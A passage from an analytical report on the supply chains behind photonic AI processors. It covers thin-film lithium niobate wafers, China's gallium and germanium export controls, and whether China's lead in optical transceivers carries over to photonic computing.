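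Many films break because lithium niobate expands much more than silicon when heated, so the step that splits the crystal also strains the bond. In *薄膜铌酸锂迎来产业窗口 人工晶体材料国产化站上新台阶* (证券时报 [Securities Times], 2026), Hu Wen, president of NanoLN, a company in Jinan, China, compared the task to cutting a crystal half a millimetre thick into a thousand parallel slices. Foreign researchers began trying to commercialise the process in the 1990s. NanoLN started in 2010 and took about five years to produce films in quantity.

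A chip factory then cuts the circuit into the film. Liu and colleagues bought a commercial 4-inch wafer with a 360-nanometre film, printed the pattern with deep-ultraviolet light and removed half the film's thickness with argon ions, leaving ridges that guide the light. They covered the ridges with glass, opened windows in it and laid down gold electrodes. Six of the 12 chips they tested met the targets for both speed and voltage.

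TFLN circuits can be printed with 193-nanometre light, which chip factories have used for more than twenty years. Governments therefore cannot use ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines to restrict their production. A bigger obstacle is that operators of ordinary silicon factories are wary of lithium, because its ions can drift into transistors and spoil them.

### Who makes the crystal, the wafers and the chips

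Crystal, thin-film wafers and finished chips come from mostly different companies, and a large share of one market says little about the others.

| Product | China | Japan | Europe and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk crystal | CASTECH, TDG, Hengyuan | Shin-Etsu, Sumitomo Metal Mining, Yamaju | No large American supplier |
| Thin-film wafers | NanoLN, Novel Si Integration, iSABers | NGK | Soitec |
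| Finished chips | AFR, Niobium Optoelectronics, Liobate, Ori-Chip | Sumitomo Electric | HyperLight (made in Taiwan), CCRAFT |

Bulk crystal has the most suppliers. Much of it, like its close relative lithium tantalate, goes into radio filters for phones. MarketPublishers' *Global Lithium Niobate Single Crystal Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) lists ten major makers, nearly all Japanese or Chinese. Narang and Levine (2025), in *The Supply Chain Chokepoints in Quantum*, estimate that China produces 60 to 70% of high-quality crystal, but they give no source, and one of them works for a fund that invests in quantum companies. They also estimate that a useful American crystal plant would cost $100 million to $300 million, far less than the tens of billions an advanced chip factory costs.

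China's crystal industry seems to be gaining. The Zhejiang company TDG held over half of the Chinese market for lithium niobate and tantalate crystal and had begun small exports to Japan and South Korea, according to its annual report as described by Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service. By August 2026 it was mass-producing 8-inch lithium niobate wafers, according to 中财网's *天通股份卡位光互连核心材料* (2026). These wafers are slices of solid crystal, which still have to be made into thin films.

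Thin-film wafer production is the tightest stage of the supply chain. NanoLN has more than half of the world market, and its factory is close to full capacity, according to Securities Times. The company has land for a second plant in Jinan, but the plant is still being designed, and an industry source told the newspaper that adding capacity and getting customer approval often take years. In April 2026, NanoLN received money from a fund linked to the city of Nanjing. The Chinese government has jurisdiction over all of NanoLN's production.

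NanoLN's competitors include NGK in Japan, Soitec in France and Novel Si Integration in Shanghai, according to Securities Times. 中财网's *AI集群光互联升级 薄膜铌酸锂衬底迎量产拐点* (2026), a summary of a broker's note, adds the Chinese company iSABers. Some of their production lines are more advanced than others. Soitec is the most important of them for Europe. It already splits silicon films from wafers on an industrial scale and sells lithium tantalate films for phone filters, so it has less to learn than a newcomer.

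The European Union has funded an alternative through a research project called ELENA. In June 2025 the project said that the field had relied on a single commercial supplier outside the EU. Its report, CORDIS's *European electro-optic and nonlinear PIC platform based on lithium niobate*, describes the first thin-film lithium niobate wafers made in Europe, which are 150 millimetres across, and a process design kit, the files that outside customers need to design a chip for a factory. This work proves that Europe can make the wafers, but the report gives no production volumes and doesn't show that Europe can make enough of them at a good price.

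ELENA also laid the groundwork for a foundry open to outside customers. CCRAFT, a spin-off from the Swiss research centre CSEM, offers that service from Neuchâtel. Switzerland is outside the EU and licenses its own exports, so the EU would need Swiss help to use the foundry as leverage.

The Austrian research centre Silicon Austria Labs announced its first 8-inch TFLN wafer in September 2025. The advance was in patterning and etching, according to Optica's *SAL Unveils First 8-Inch TFLN Wafer for Scalable Integrated Photonics* (2025), so it adds more to Europe's ability to make chips than to its supply of blank wafers. The centre drew its patterns with an electron beam, which is precise but too slow for large volumes. It planned to let partners share production runs from 2026. Germany's Fraunhofer HHI will do the same from January 2027, according to its *Accelerating Next-Gen Photonics*.

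The United States is stronger in chip design. HyperLight, based in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2026 to have two Taiwanese companies, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and its subsidiary Wavetek, make its TFLN chips in volume. Wavetek already had a customer-approved 6-inch line, and UMC is adding 8-inch production. HyperLight later raised $80 million in a round led by the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. *HyperLight looks to scale thin-film lithium niobate with Taiwan foundries* (2026) describes the company as a Harvard spin-out, and Harvard is on NanoLN's list of customers. HyperLight's announcement did not name its wafer supplier. If that supplier is NanoLN, China could interrupt production of HyperLight's chips in Taiwan.

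China has several chip makers. In June 2025, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's CHIPX centre announced a pilot line that can process 12,000 6-inch wafers a year, according to The Quantum Insider's *China Ramps Up Photonic Chip Production With Eye on AI and Quantum Computing* (2025). In 2026, Lenovo's investment arm backed Niobium Optoelectronics in a funding round worth several hundred million yuan, according to DIGITIMES's *Lenovo Capital backs Niobium Optoelectronics in Series B funding for TFLN chips*. However, Securities Times considers HyperLight and Sumitomo Electric to be ahead.

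The current size of the business is unclear. Two HyperLight executives wrote in *TFLN* (Optics & Photonics News, October 2026) that the technology had reached qualified, high-volume manufacturing. Securities Times reported in December that some long-distance products were shipping, but some chips for data centres were still samples under test. These accounts can both be true if HyperLight's production line is ready but its largest customers have not yet ordered much.

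The broker's forecast summarised in 中财网's article on TDG looks far too high. The forecast is that world demand will exceed 500,000 8-inch TFLN wafers in 2026, against a supply of about 300,000. If each modulator takes up 5 square millimetres and half of them work, 500,000 wafers would yield about 1.5 billion working modulators. That is enough for some 180 million transceivers with eight modulators each, but the industry sells only tens of millions of fast transceivers, and most of those use other materials.

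### Which photonic processors use it

The German company Q.ANT builds its chips in TFLN with the Stuttgart institute IMS CHIPS, on a pilot line designed for up to 1,000 wafers a year. Lightmatter's photonic processor uses silicon photonics instead, as does Lightelligence's PACE, which multiplies 64-by-64 matrices about a billion times a second. Silicon modulators can easily reach that rate. Photonic computers can therefore do without TFLN, at least at the speeds companies have shown so far.

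TFLN modulators are also large, which is a drawback for computing. Liu and colleagues' modulator is 10 millimetres long and, with its electrodes, about half a millimetre wide. A 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 weights, and one such modulator for each weight would cover 20,480 square millimetres, more than the usable area of a 6-inch wafer. Making the modulator a tenth as long would raise its half-wave voltage to about 29 volts. Designers can instead send many weights through a few fast modulators in turn, or store the weights in smaller, slower components.

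If a processor uses TFLN only for its 64 input modulators, half of the modulators work, and the manufacturer can pick out the good ones, a 6-inch wafer would supply about 25 processors. A million processors would then take 40,000 wafers, or more than three years of CHIPX's capacity. Their lasers would need only 1,200 indium phosphide wafers of the same size, by the more generous of the estimates in the previous section. Putting all 64 modulators on one chip would require a much better yield, because if each had an independent 50% chance of failing, even a group of ten would all work only about once in a thousand attempts.

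As with indium phosphide, a shortage of wafers could thus hold back mass production but would hardly stop a prototype.

### What could replace it

Silicon is the easiest substitute because factories already make silicon modulators in volume. They are somewhat slower than TFLN modulators and lose more light, so the computer needs more or stronger lasers. Switching also takes time because the waveguides, voltages and control electronics all have to change. Q.ANT would have to design a new processor.

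Lithium tantalate is the closest match in performance. The market research company TrendForce says that it responds about as strongly to a voltage as lithium niobate and tolerates intense light better. That could help a processor, because strong light and steady voltages make lithium niobate modulators drift and multiply by the wrong number. Lithium tantalate also has a more complete supply chain because it is used in phone filters. But NanoLN is expanding its production of lithium tantalate films too, so a buyer who wanted to avoid Chinese control would still need a supplier such as Soitec.

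In good films, barium titanate's Pockels effect is more than ten times as strong as lithium niobate's, so its modulators can be much shorter. Manufacturers can grow it directly on a prepared silicon wafer, without bonding or splitting a crystal. PsiQuantum makes its own barium titanate films in California for its quantum computer, which shows that a well-funded company can build a supply outside China. The material is harder to use at very high frequencies because it slows and weakens the electrical signal, but this may not matter for a processor running at a few gigahertz. Few companies can grow good films, so a buyer who switches from lithium niobate might still depend on a small group of suppliers.

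Some polymers also respond more strongly than lithium niobate and work above 100 gigahertz. The manufacturer warms the polymer and applies a strong electric field to line up its molecules, then cools it to fix them in place. Heat can undo the alignment, and oxygen and light can damage the molecules. Lightwave Logic, an American company, has spent years on these problems. Polymers can be added to silicon chips late in production, so they would be attractive if they lasted long enough in a hot server.

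Kyushu University and Sumitomo Chemical in Japan are developing another option, potassium sodium niobate. They tested a modulator made of it at 180 billion symbols per second, according to Photonics Online's *Kyushu University And Sumitomo Chemical Demonstrate High Optical Modulation Efficiency*. The material is much further from mass production than silicon or lithium tantalate.

### Does any government restrict exports?

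China does not appear to require a specific licence to export lithium niobate. NanoLN sells to more than 300 companies and research institutes worldwide, and Securities Times discussed its expansion without mentioning export permits. This suggests that no such licence is required but does not prove it. China's 2025 lithium controls covered batteries, their materials and the equipment to make them. The day before those rules were due to take effect, China suspended them until 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

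The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States, Japan and most European countries coordinate their export controls, has for years listed several optical crystals, such as zinc germanium phosphide, but not lithium niobate. It also lists some finished modulators for analog signals, the kind of signal photonic processors use. Modulators that work at 20 gigahertz or more are covered only if they lose no more than 3 decibels of light and have a half-wave voltage below 3.3 volts at low frequencies. Liu and colleagues' packaged device meets the voltage limit but loses too much light to be covered.

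China could add TFLN wafers to its control list as quickly as it added indium phosphide in February 2025. Companies developing faster optical links, the main market for the wafers, would suffer first. Lightmatter could carry on as before. Q.ANT and other TFLN developers would have to compete for wafers from Soitec and NGK, but a small company with modest needs would probably find enough.

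## How far do China's gallium and germanium restrictions reach?

China has restricted exports of gallium and germanium since 2023. Photonic hardware contains both metals, though mostly in tiny amounts.

Germanium detectors turn light back into electric current at the end of a photonic circuit. Silicon cannot detect the light it guides, because the photons carry too little energy to lift an electron across its bandgap. Germanium has a smaller bandgap, so it absorbs the photons and frees charge, which an electric field draws out as current. To make the detector, a foundry passes germane, a gas of germanium and hydrogen, over the hot silicon wafer, where it leaves a thin layer of germanium. Indium gallium arsenide would also work, but manufacturers usually grow it on indium phosphide rather than silicon.

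Germanium is also used in ordinary electronics, where adding it to the silicon base of a bipolar transistor lets electrons cross faster. These silicon-germanium transistors often drive modulators and amplify the weak currents from detectors. Gallium arsenide is used in fast radio transistors and in lasers, including the quantum-dot lasers that could partly replace indium phosphide. Silicon-germanium is already replacing gallium arsenide in some transistors, according to *Gallium*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary for that metal (Schnebele, 2026).

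### By-products of aluminium and zinc

Almost all gallium comes from bauxite, an aluminium ore that contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. When refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda, some of the gallium dissolves too, and it builds up as they reuse the liquid. A refinery with the right equipment can capture the gallium on a resin and recover the metal by electrolysis. A little gallium also comes from the residues of zinc processing.

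China produced about 900,000 kilograms of primary gallium in 2025, or 99% of the world's supply, by Schnebele's estimate. Russia produced 6,000 and Japan 3,000. These figures exclude recycled metal and refer to gallium about 99.99% pure. Chip makers need gallium with at least a hundred times fewer impurities, and companies in several countries can refine it to that level.

China's share of gallium production has more to do with equipment than with geology. At perfect recovery, its output would require 18 million tonnes of average bauxite, and the aluminium industry processes several hundred million tonnes a year. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium between 2013 and 2016. Powers-Riggs, Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, attribute China's dominance largely to industrial policies that pushed competitors out.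 Schnebele estimates that idle plants in countries other than China, Japan and Russia could make about 100,000 kilograms a year, five times what the United States uses. A high price can therefore increase gallium production substantially, but only after someone restarts or builds a plant.

Germanium comes mainly from zinc ores and some lignite coals. China is the largest producer, but the Geological Survey gives no percentage because most producers don't publish their output. The consultancy Project Blue put China's share of refined germanium at nearly 60% in 2023, according to *China lifts export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to US*. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), the Survey's summary for the metal, lists the United States, Belgium, Canada, Germany and Russia as the other countries known to process or recycle it commercially. A Canadian refinery, for example, recovers germanium from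 some of an Alaskan mine's zinc concentrate.

### From licences to a suspended ban

In July 2023 China announced that exporters would need a licence from 1 August for eight gallium items and six germanium items, according to Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023). The list includes the metals, gallium arsenide, germanium dioxide and germanium wafers. Exporters apply through the provincial commerce department and the Ministry of Commerce decides, according to China Justice Observer's *China Imposes Export Controls on Gallium and Germanium* (2023). They must also disclose how their customers will use the material.

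The ministry went further on 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its own controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Clause I of *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* bans exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. Clause II bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", whoever the buyer is, and orders stricter checks on graphite. The notice also says that anyone, in any country, who passes Chinese-made items to an American buyer in breach of these rules may face legal action. Thomson Reuters noted that China's earlier export rules had no such broad ban on re-export.

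Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. On 9 November the ministry suspended Clause II until 27 November 2026. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The truce expires earlier, on 10 January, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), so the two governments have to settle the wider dispute before the suspension ends.

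The White House described the Busan deal as the de facto removal of the controls China had imposed since 2023. The ministry's *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) is much narrower, a single sentence that suspends only Clause II. Exporters still need a licence for every listed gallium and germanium item, whatever its destination. Clause I also remains in force, as Global Times confirmed in November 2026. On a plain reading, the paragraph on third countries does too, at least for military sales. A German trader who resold Chinese gallium to an American radar manufacturer could still face legal action in China.

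In a separate dispute, China restricted dual-use exports to Japan, including gallium and germanium, in January 2026 after Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi spoke about possible intervention in a Taiwan crisis, according to Asian Metal's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after four-month hiatus* (2026).

### What happened to trade and prices

Exporters rushed to ship before licensing began. Global Times (2023) reported that China exported 7.58 tonnes of gallium products in July 2023, almost five times the June figure, and none in August. The table shows what followed, using figures from Tolcin and Schnebele. Most of the 2025 figures are estimates.

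| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's exports of germanium metal, January to September (kg) | 36,656 | 18,787 | 7,520 |
| US imports of germanium metal (kg) | 22,000 | 21,000 | 7,000 |
| US imports of germanium in dioxide (kg) | 14,000 | 11,000 | 17,000 |
| Germanium metal price in Europe (per kg) | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |
| US imports of gallium metal (kg) | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
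| US consumption of gallium (kg) | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |
| Average price of US gallium imports (per kg) | $365 | $439 | $580 |

China's exports of germanium metal fell by 79% in two years. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025, which Tolcin attributes to the ban. But American buyers bought more germanium dioxide, probably to get ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods, so US imports of metal and dioxide combined fell by only a quarter, from 32,000 kilograms to 24,000.

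Powers-Riggs and colleagues found that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025, yet American imports more than doubled. Most of the imported metal came from Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Slovakia, which produce little or no primary gallium but recycle scrap from chip factories. Some of it may have been Chinese gallium shipped indirectly. The import total may also count some metal twice, because one of the main suppliers, Neo Performance Materials, has plants in both Canada and the United States and probably moves gallium between them. But double counting would not explain why American consumption rose slightly. Through 2025, the ban raised the price of gallium for American factories but did not reduce how much they used.

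Some of the indirect trade was illegal under Chinese law. In July 2025 an American company reported that Chinese suppliers were mislabelling gallium and sending it through third countries. Gallium is easy to hide because buyers need so little of it. Some legal trade also went through third countries. According to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*, Chinese customs recorded no direct exports of either metal to the United States after licensing began. But American statistics, which go by country of origin, show that China supplied 41% of imported germanium metal from 2021 to 2024. The 2024 ban therefore had little direct trade to stop. The threat against resellers probably had more effect, since it came just before American imports of germanium metal fell sharply.

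The gallium shortage outside China worsened in 2026, during the suspension. The price reached $1,850 per kilogram in April, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while prices inside China held steady. By late May, one company was selling high-purity gallium abroad for over $2,300, according to SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply*. Jennings and Nurmamat (2026) reported that Japan received no gallium from China in January or February, compared with 8,007 kilograms in the same months of 2025. In May, Japan received 6,000 kilograms and was the only country to receive any, according to Nurmamat's *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (2026). China's germanium exports to Japan had still not resumed.

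Powers-Riggs and colleagues offer four possible reasons why the suspension brought so little relief: a backlog of applications, real concern about military uses, a wish to help Chinese chip companies, and a wish to keep bargaining power. The backlog explanation looks weakest, because the ministry was evidently able to process applications. AXT, the substrate maker, generally received permits to send gallium arsenide to customers in Asia and Europe, but by early 2026 had received none for the United States, where its customers counted as "dual use". The other three explanations are compatible with one another, and under any of them officials can use the licensing system to do case by case what Clause II did openly.

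The Geological Survey has estimated that a total ban on both metals could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about half of it in semiconductors. The total loss would be about 40 times the roughly $81 million that the United States spent on importing gallium metal, germanium metal and germanium dioxide in 2025. Losses can plausibly far exceed spending on an input when factories cannot run without it. However, the estimate is for a complete cut-off, which American buyers have never faced.

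### New supply outside China

Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. In November 2025, the US government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. Powers-Riggs and colleagues expect projects funded by the Pentagon and other US agencies to reach full capacity in mid-2027 at the earliest. The US would need only 20,000 kilograms a year to cover its consumption, so a few modest plants could end its dependence on China if they survived a fall in price. China can produce about 1.6 million kilograms a year and makes little more than half that, so it has ample room to raise output and undercut them.

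Recycling helps less than the import figures suggest. Factories recover gallium from their own offcuts, but market sources told Argus, a price-reporting company, that hardly anyone recovers it from old phones and other discarded products because each contains so little. Neo said a limited supply of scrap was holding back its growth. Most of that scrap began as Chinese metal, so the supply will shrink if new gallium stops arriving. Germanium is easier to recycle. American companies already recover it from old military lenses and windows as well as from factory waste, though Tolcin found too little information to estimate how much.

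### How much germanium is in a billion detectors?

A typical on-chip detector might be 20 micrometres long, 5 wide and half a micrometre thick, though many are smaller. With a volume of 50 cubic micrometres and germanium's density of 5.32 grams per cubic centimetre, it contains about 0.27 billionths of a gram of germanium. A billion such detectors contain about 0.27 grams, which costs about a dollar at the average 2025 price.

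This leaves out waste. Suppose the foundry coats each whole 300-millimetre wafer with a germanium film half a micrometre thick, which weighs 0.19 grams, and then etches nearly all of it away. Suppose also that each processor is as large as a lithography machine can normally print in one exposure, and has 64 outputs with two detectors each to handle negative weights. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, so a billion detectors take 130,000 wafers. Half of the chips might fail, and perhaps only a tenth of the germanium in the gas ends up in the film.

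| Assumption | Germanium for a billion detectors |
|---|---|
| Detectors only | 0.27 g |
| Film over whole wafers | 24 kg |
| Half of the chips also fail | 49 kg |
| Only a tenth of the germanium also reaches the film | 490 kg |

World germanium output is uncertain, but older estimates put it above 100 tonnes a year. Even the last amount in the table, enough for almost 8 million processors, is less than 0.5% of 100 tonnes and 2% of what the United States imported in 2025, after the ban. The silicon-germanium in the electronics adds very little. A layer 50 nanometres thick over a whole wafer, with one germanium atom for every four of silicon, contains about 4 milligrams of germanium.

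Restrictions on germanium exports are very unlikely to stop anyone from making detectors. Even in the most wasteful case, the germanium for one processor costs about 30 cents at the highest European price of 2025, so foundries could easily outbid the makers of optical fibre and infrared lenses. China also has little chance of targeting a particular foundry, because foundries buy germane gas from companies that can make it from Canadian or recycled germanium. A shortage of germane could do more harm, because the gas must be extremely pure and a foundry cannot quickly qualify a new supplier. But such a shortage would come from problems at chemical plants, and China's share of refined germanium is little guide to who owns them.

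### Why whole wafers are different

Solid wafers use far more of both metals. A germanium wafer 4 inches across and 0.2 millimetres thick contains about 8 grams, the same amount as 30 billion of the detectors above. Manufacturers use such wafers mainly to make solar cells for satellites. Semiconductor Today reported that AXT's quarterly sales of germanium substrates fell from $2.9 million in mid-2024 to $272,000 in mid-2026. Germanium became much more expensive over that period, so the number of wafers sold must have fallen even further. Weak demand may have contributed to the drop.

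A 6-inch gallium arsenide wafer 0.675 millimetres thick contains about 31 grams of gallium. The United States imported 110,000 kilograms of gallium arsenide wafers in 2025 for about $120 million, or $1,090 per kilogram. At the average import price of gallium that year, the gallium in a kilogram of wafers was worth $280, about a quarter of the wafers' price. At the April 2026 price, it would be worth $890. Wafer makers in Japan and Germany have to pay roughly the April 2026 price for gallium, while their competitors in China can buy it at the domestic price. Indium, by comparison, accounts for less than 1% of the price of an indium phosphide wafer.

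Even so, photonic computing would need little gallium compared with other industries. If quantum-dot lasers matched indium phosphide lasers in size, power and yield, a million photonic processors would take the same 1,200 six-inch wafers estimated earlier. Those wafers would contain 37 kilograms of gallium, whereas one American THAAD missile-defence battery needs roughly 77 kilograms, according to Powers-Riggs and colleagues.

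China requires export licences for gallium arsenide wafers as well as the metal, so the more practical risk is that a laser maker that depends on a Chinese supplier could suddenly lose its wafers. It could turn to Sumitomo Electric in Japan or Freiberger in Germany, if they could get enough gallium. Growing the lasers directly on silicon would reduce the risk further, because a 5-micrometre layer of gallium arsenide covering a 12-inch silicon wafer contains less than a gram of gallium.

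## Does China's lead in optical transceivers carry over to photonic processors?

China's lead in optical transceivers partly carries over to photonic processors. Chinese companies make most of the world's transceivers, the modules that link machines in a data centre. Transceivers and photonic processors both contain lasers, modulators and detectors, and Chinese companies know how to join these components cheaply and in large numbers. But a processor also has to do accurate arithmetic, and transceiver companies have little experience of that.

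### What is inside a transceiver

A common type of transceiver sends 800 gigabits per second through eight fibres and receives as much through eight others. A signal-processing chip cleans up the incoming electrical signal and divides it into eight streams. Each stream drives a modulator, which sets laser light to one of four brightness levels about 53 billion times a second. Each level represents two bits, so each fibre carries about 106 gigabits per second, of which about 100 are data and most of the rest help to correct errors. To receive data, eight detectors turn the arriving light into current, amplifiers strengthen it, and the signal-processing chip identifies which of the four levels each reading represents.

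No country leads in every part:

| Part | Strongest suppliers |
|---|---|
| Laser | United States and Japan, with China gaining |
| Modulator | United States and Japan where it is part of the laser chip; for silicon, Chinese companies design some of their own, but the leading foundries are elsewhere |
| Detector | No clear leader |
| Signal-processing chip | United States, with production in Taiwan |
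| Fibre attachment | China, with strong competitors in Japan and the United States |
| Assembly and final testing | China |
| Test instruments | United States and Japan |

The signal-processing chips come mostly from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, according to *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* in the Chinese trade publication 半导体产业纵横. The United States could try to cripple Chinese transceiver production by withholding these chips. But American cloud companies are among the largest buyers of the finished transceivers, so their data centres would soon run short of them.

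### How large is China's share?

Two figures for China's lead in optical transceivers are widely cited. Counterpoint, a market research company, estimates that Chinese companies provide nearly two-thirds of the world's transceivers, as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, gives a figure of 56%, which appears as China's market share in the headline but as manufacturing capacity in the summary.

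If Martindale's 56% is the share of capacity located in China, the two figures are consistent, because Counterpoint would be counting by owner and so including Chinese companies' factories abroad. If both figures are market shares, they conflict. The difference between owner and location matters for policy because Beijing can stop exports from a factory in Suzhou much more easily than from a Chinese-owned one in Thailand.

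China's share is higher for the fastest modules. 半导体产业纵横 puts it at over 70% of shipments at 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits per second, the speeds most in demand for AI data centres.

Zhongji Innolight, whose main operations are in Suzhou, has about 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers. The market research company LightCounting ranked it first and Chengdu-based Eoptolink second among the world's transceiver makers by revenue, and valued the 2025 market for Ethernet transceivers at about $23.8 billion, according to Caijing's *美国拟禁止进口中国新款光模块，影响几何？* (2026).

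Both companies also manufacture in Thailand. Innolight and other leading suppliers have been adding capacity there and in Malaysia since 2024, and 半导体产业纵横 says that by 2025 their plants outside China alone could meet American demand. Those plants probably still depend on China for many small optical parts, so a Chinese export ban could slow them.

### Which skills would transfer?

Assembly is the most obvious one. Light leaves a laser chip in a small spot, which has to line up with an equally small waveguide. If two beams of radius w meet with a sideways offset d, the fraction of light that crosses is exp(−d²/w²). Between two ordinary fibres, where w is about 4.6 micrometres, an offset of 1 micrometre loses 5% of the light. Between a laser and a waveguide where w is 1.5 micrometres, the same offset loses 36%.

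Assembly machines often switch the laser on, move the part in tiny steps until the most light gets through, and fix it with glue that hardens under ultraviolet light. The machine also has to allow for the glue shrinking as it sets. Making a photonic processor requires these same methods, along with what a factory's staff learn from using them millions of times a year, such as which glues creep in the heat and how to find a bad laser before it ruins an expensive module.

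In 2025 RoboTechnik, a Chinese company based in Suzhou, completed its purchase of ficonTEC, a German manufacturer of machines that align and assemble photonic chips. Western chip companies use ficonTEC's machines too. Because the factory is in Germany, the German government still has some control over its exports.

Chinese companies can also scale up production quickly. In April 2026 Google ordered 12 million optical modules of a newer kind, which sit close to the processor instead of plugging into the front of a switch. Innolight won 60% of the order and Eoptolink the rest, according to 半导体产业纵横. No photonic processor has come close to such volumes, so this experience would be more useful in a future mass market than to today's developers.

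Other parts of a photonic processor are much less familiar to a transceiver manufacturer. The photonic chip in an 800-gigabit transceiver has eight modulators. A processor that holds a 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 weights, and each may need its own electrical connection. Engineers usually make these connections with thousands of tiny solder joints, either by stacking the photonic chip on an electronic one or by placing the two side by side on a shared base. This work is closer to packaging GPUs than to assembling transceivers.

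The transceiver industry is itself moving toward co-packaged optics, in which the optical parts share a package with the switch chip. TSMC and the American foundry GlobalFoundries are ahead in making the silicon photonics, and 半导体产业纵横 acknowledges that Chinese companies are weaker there. But TFC, a Chinese maker of fibre connectors and other optical parts, supplies parts for Nvidia's co-packaged switches. As the optics move closer to the processor, however, the hardest work may go to companies that already package advanced chips.

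The gap in accuracy is bigger. A transceiver only has to distinguish four levels of light, so neighbouring levels are a third of the full range apart. 8-bit arithmetic uses 256 levels, which are 1/255 of the range apart, or 85 times closer together. A processor can make up some of the difference by running more slowly, because most of the noise in a transceiver's receiver comes from the amplifier and falls with the square root of the speed. Slowing down from 53 billion readings a second to 1 billion cuts this noise about sevenfold, but each detector would still need about 12 times as much light to read 256 levels as reliably as a transceiver reads four.

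Neural networks tolerate some errors, so a photonic processor does not have to compute exactly. But a transceiver can also misread about one bit in 4,000 and still recover the data perfectly, because the sender adds extra bits that the receiver uses to correct errors. An analog sum has no such error correction, so the designer has to make it accurate in the first place by measuring how each component drifts with temperature and correcting for it.

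Photonic processors also differ from transceivers in the software they need. Transceivers follow published standards, so a buyer can replace one company's module with another's. A photonic processor needs a compiler, which selling transceivers doesn't prepare a company to write. The compiler divides a neural network into matrices of the right size, assigns some steps to the electronics and corrects for the individual chip's faults.

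A developer could avoid Chinese assembly fairly easily at small volumes. Fabrinet, which has its main factories in Thailand, assembles transceivers for Nvidia, and the American manufacturer Jabil took over Intel's transceiver module business in 2023. They would charge more than Innolight, but assembly is a small part of the cost of a processor that still needs years of development. Avoiding China would be much harder at millions of units a year.

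### China's own photonic processors

The strongest Chinese designs have come mainly from a start-up and two universities.

| Processor | Developer | Published | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | Tsinghua University | 2023 | 4.6 quadrillion operations per second; 82% accuracy at sorting photographs into three classes |
| Taichi | Tsinghua University | 2024 | 160 trillion operations per second per watt; 92% accuracy on 1,623 kinds of handwritten character |
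| PACE | Lightelligence | 2025 | 64-by-64 matrix, a billion multiplications of it per second, 3 nanoseconds each |
| LightGen | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 2025 | More than 2 million optical neurons; generates and edits images |

Lightelligence's PACE is the closest of these to a general-purpose product. It combines more than 16,000 photonic components with an electronic chip for memory and control in the same package. PACE performs about 8.2 trillion operations per second, an eighth of the speed of Lightmatter's processor. This figure counts the 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions in each matrix multiplication.

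Lightelligence demonstrated PACE on Ising problems, which involve choosing +1 or −1 for each of many variables sᵢ to minimize the energy −½Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. PACE multiplies the current guess by the matrix J, uses the result to improve the guess and repeats. No step can start until the previous one finishes, so a delay of a few nanoseconds is an advantage over a GPU. A little random noise can help the search escape a poor solution. Language models are a harder test, because they need far larger matrices and errors can build up from layer to layer. The company has since announced a card called Tianshu with a 128-by-128 matrix, which holds four times as many weights as PACE's.

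The Tsinghua figures measure something different from PACE's, although they look far more impressive. ACCEL's reported efficiency of 74.8 quadrillion operations per second per watt is more than 50,000 times what Nvidia's ratings imply for an H100. Over 99% of those operations happen as light spreads through a mask whose pattern is fixed at manufacture. The mask can't load new weights, though a small electronic part of the chip can. The design is useful for a camera that always does the same job, but would be of little use to a company that wants to run a different language model every few months.

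Taichi is more flexible because it combines fixed patterns of this kind with adjustable interferometers. LightGen's developers reported that the chip was over 100 times faster and more efficient than leading electronic chips at generating images. Its network is again specialised for images, and nobody has shown that the advantage extends to ordinary AI software.

China's transceiver companies contributed little to these processors, and Innolight and Eoptolink developed none of them. Lightelligence's founder, Yichen Shen, worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and shared first authorship of a 2017 article with Nicholas Harris, who later co-founded Lightmatter. The article described a photonic chip with 56 interferometers that recognised vowels. The leading Chinese and American companies in this field therefore grew out of the same American laboratory research.

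PACE still benefits from the transceiver industry, because it uses silicon modulators, detectors and waveguides of the kinds that demand for transceivers has made cheaper and more reliable. Lightelligence also sells optical links for data centres, and in 2025 it presented an optical switching system for AI clusters with the chip designer Biren and the telecoms company ZTE. That business can fund its computing research and give its engineers production experience. The Tsinghua and Shanghai chips have less in common with transceivers because they use specialised diffractive optics, so whoever commercialises them will have to develop more of the manufacturing process.

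### The proposed American ban

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider too risky. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. Models authorised before the listing can stay on sale, but a new model or variant needs a new authorisation (Morrison Foerster, *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, 2026).

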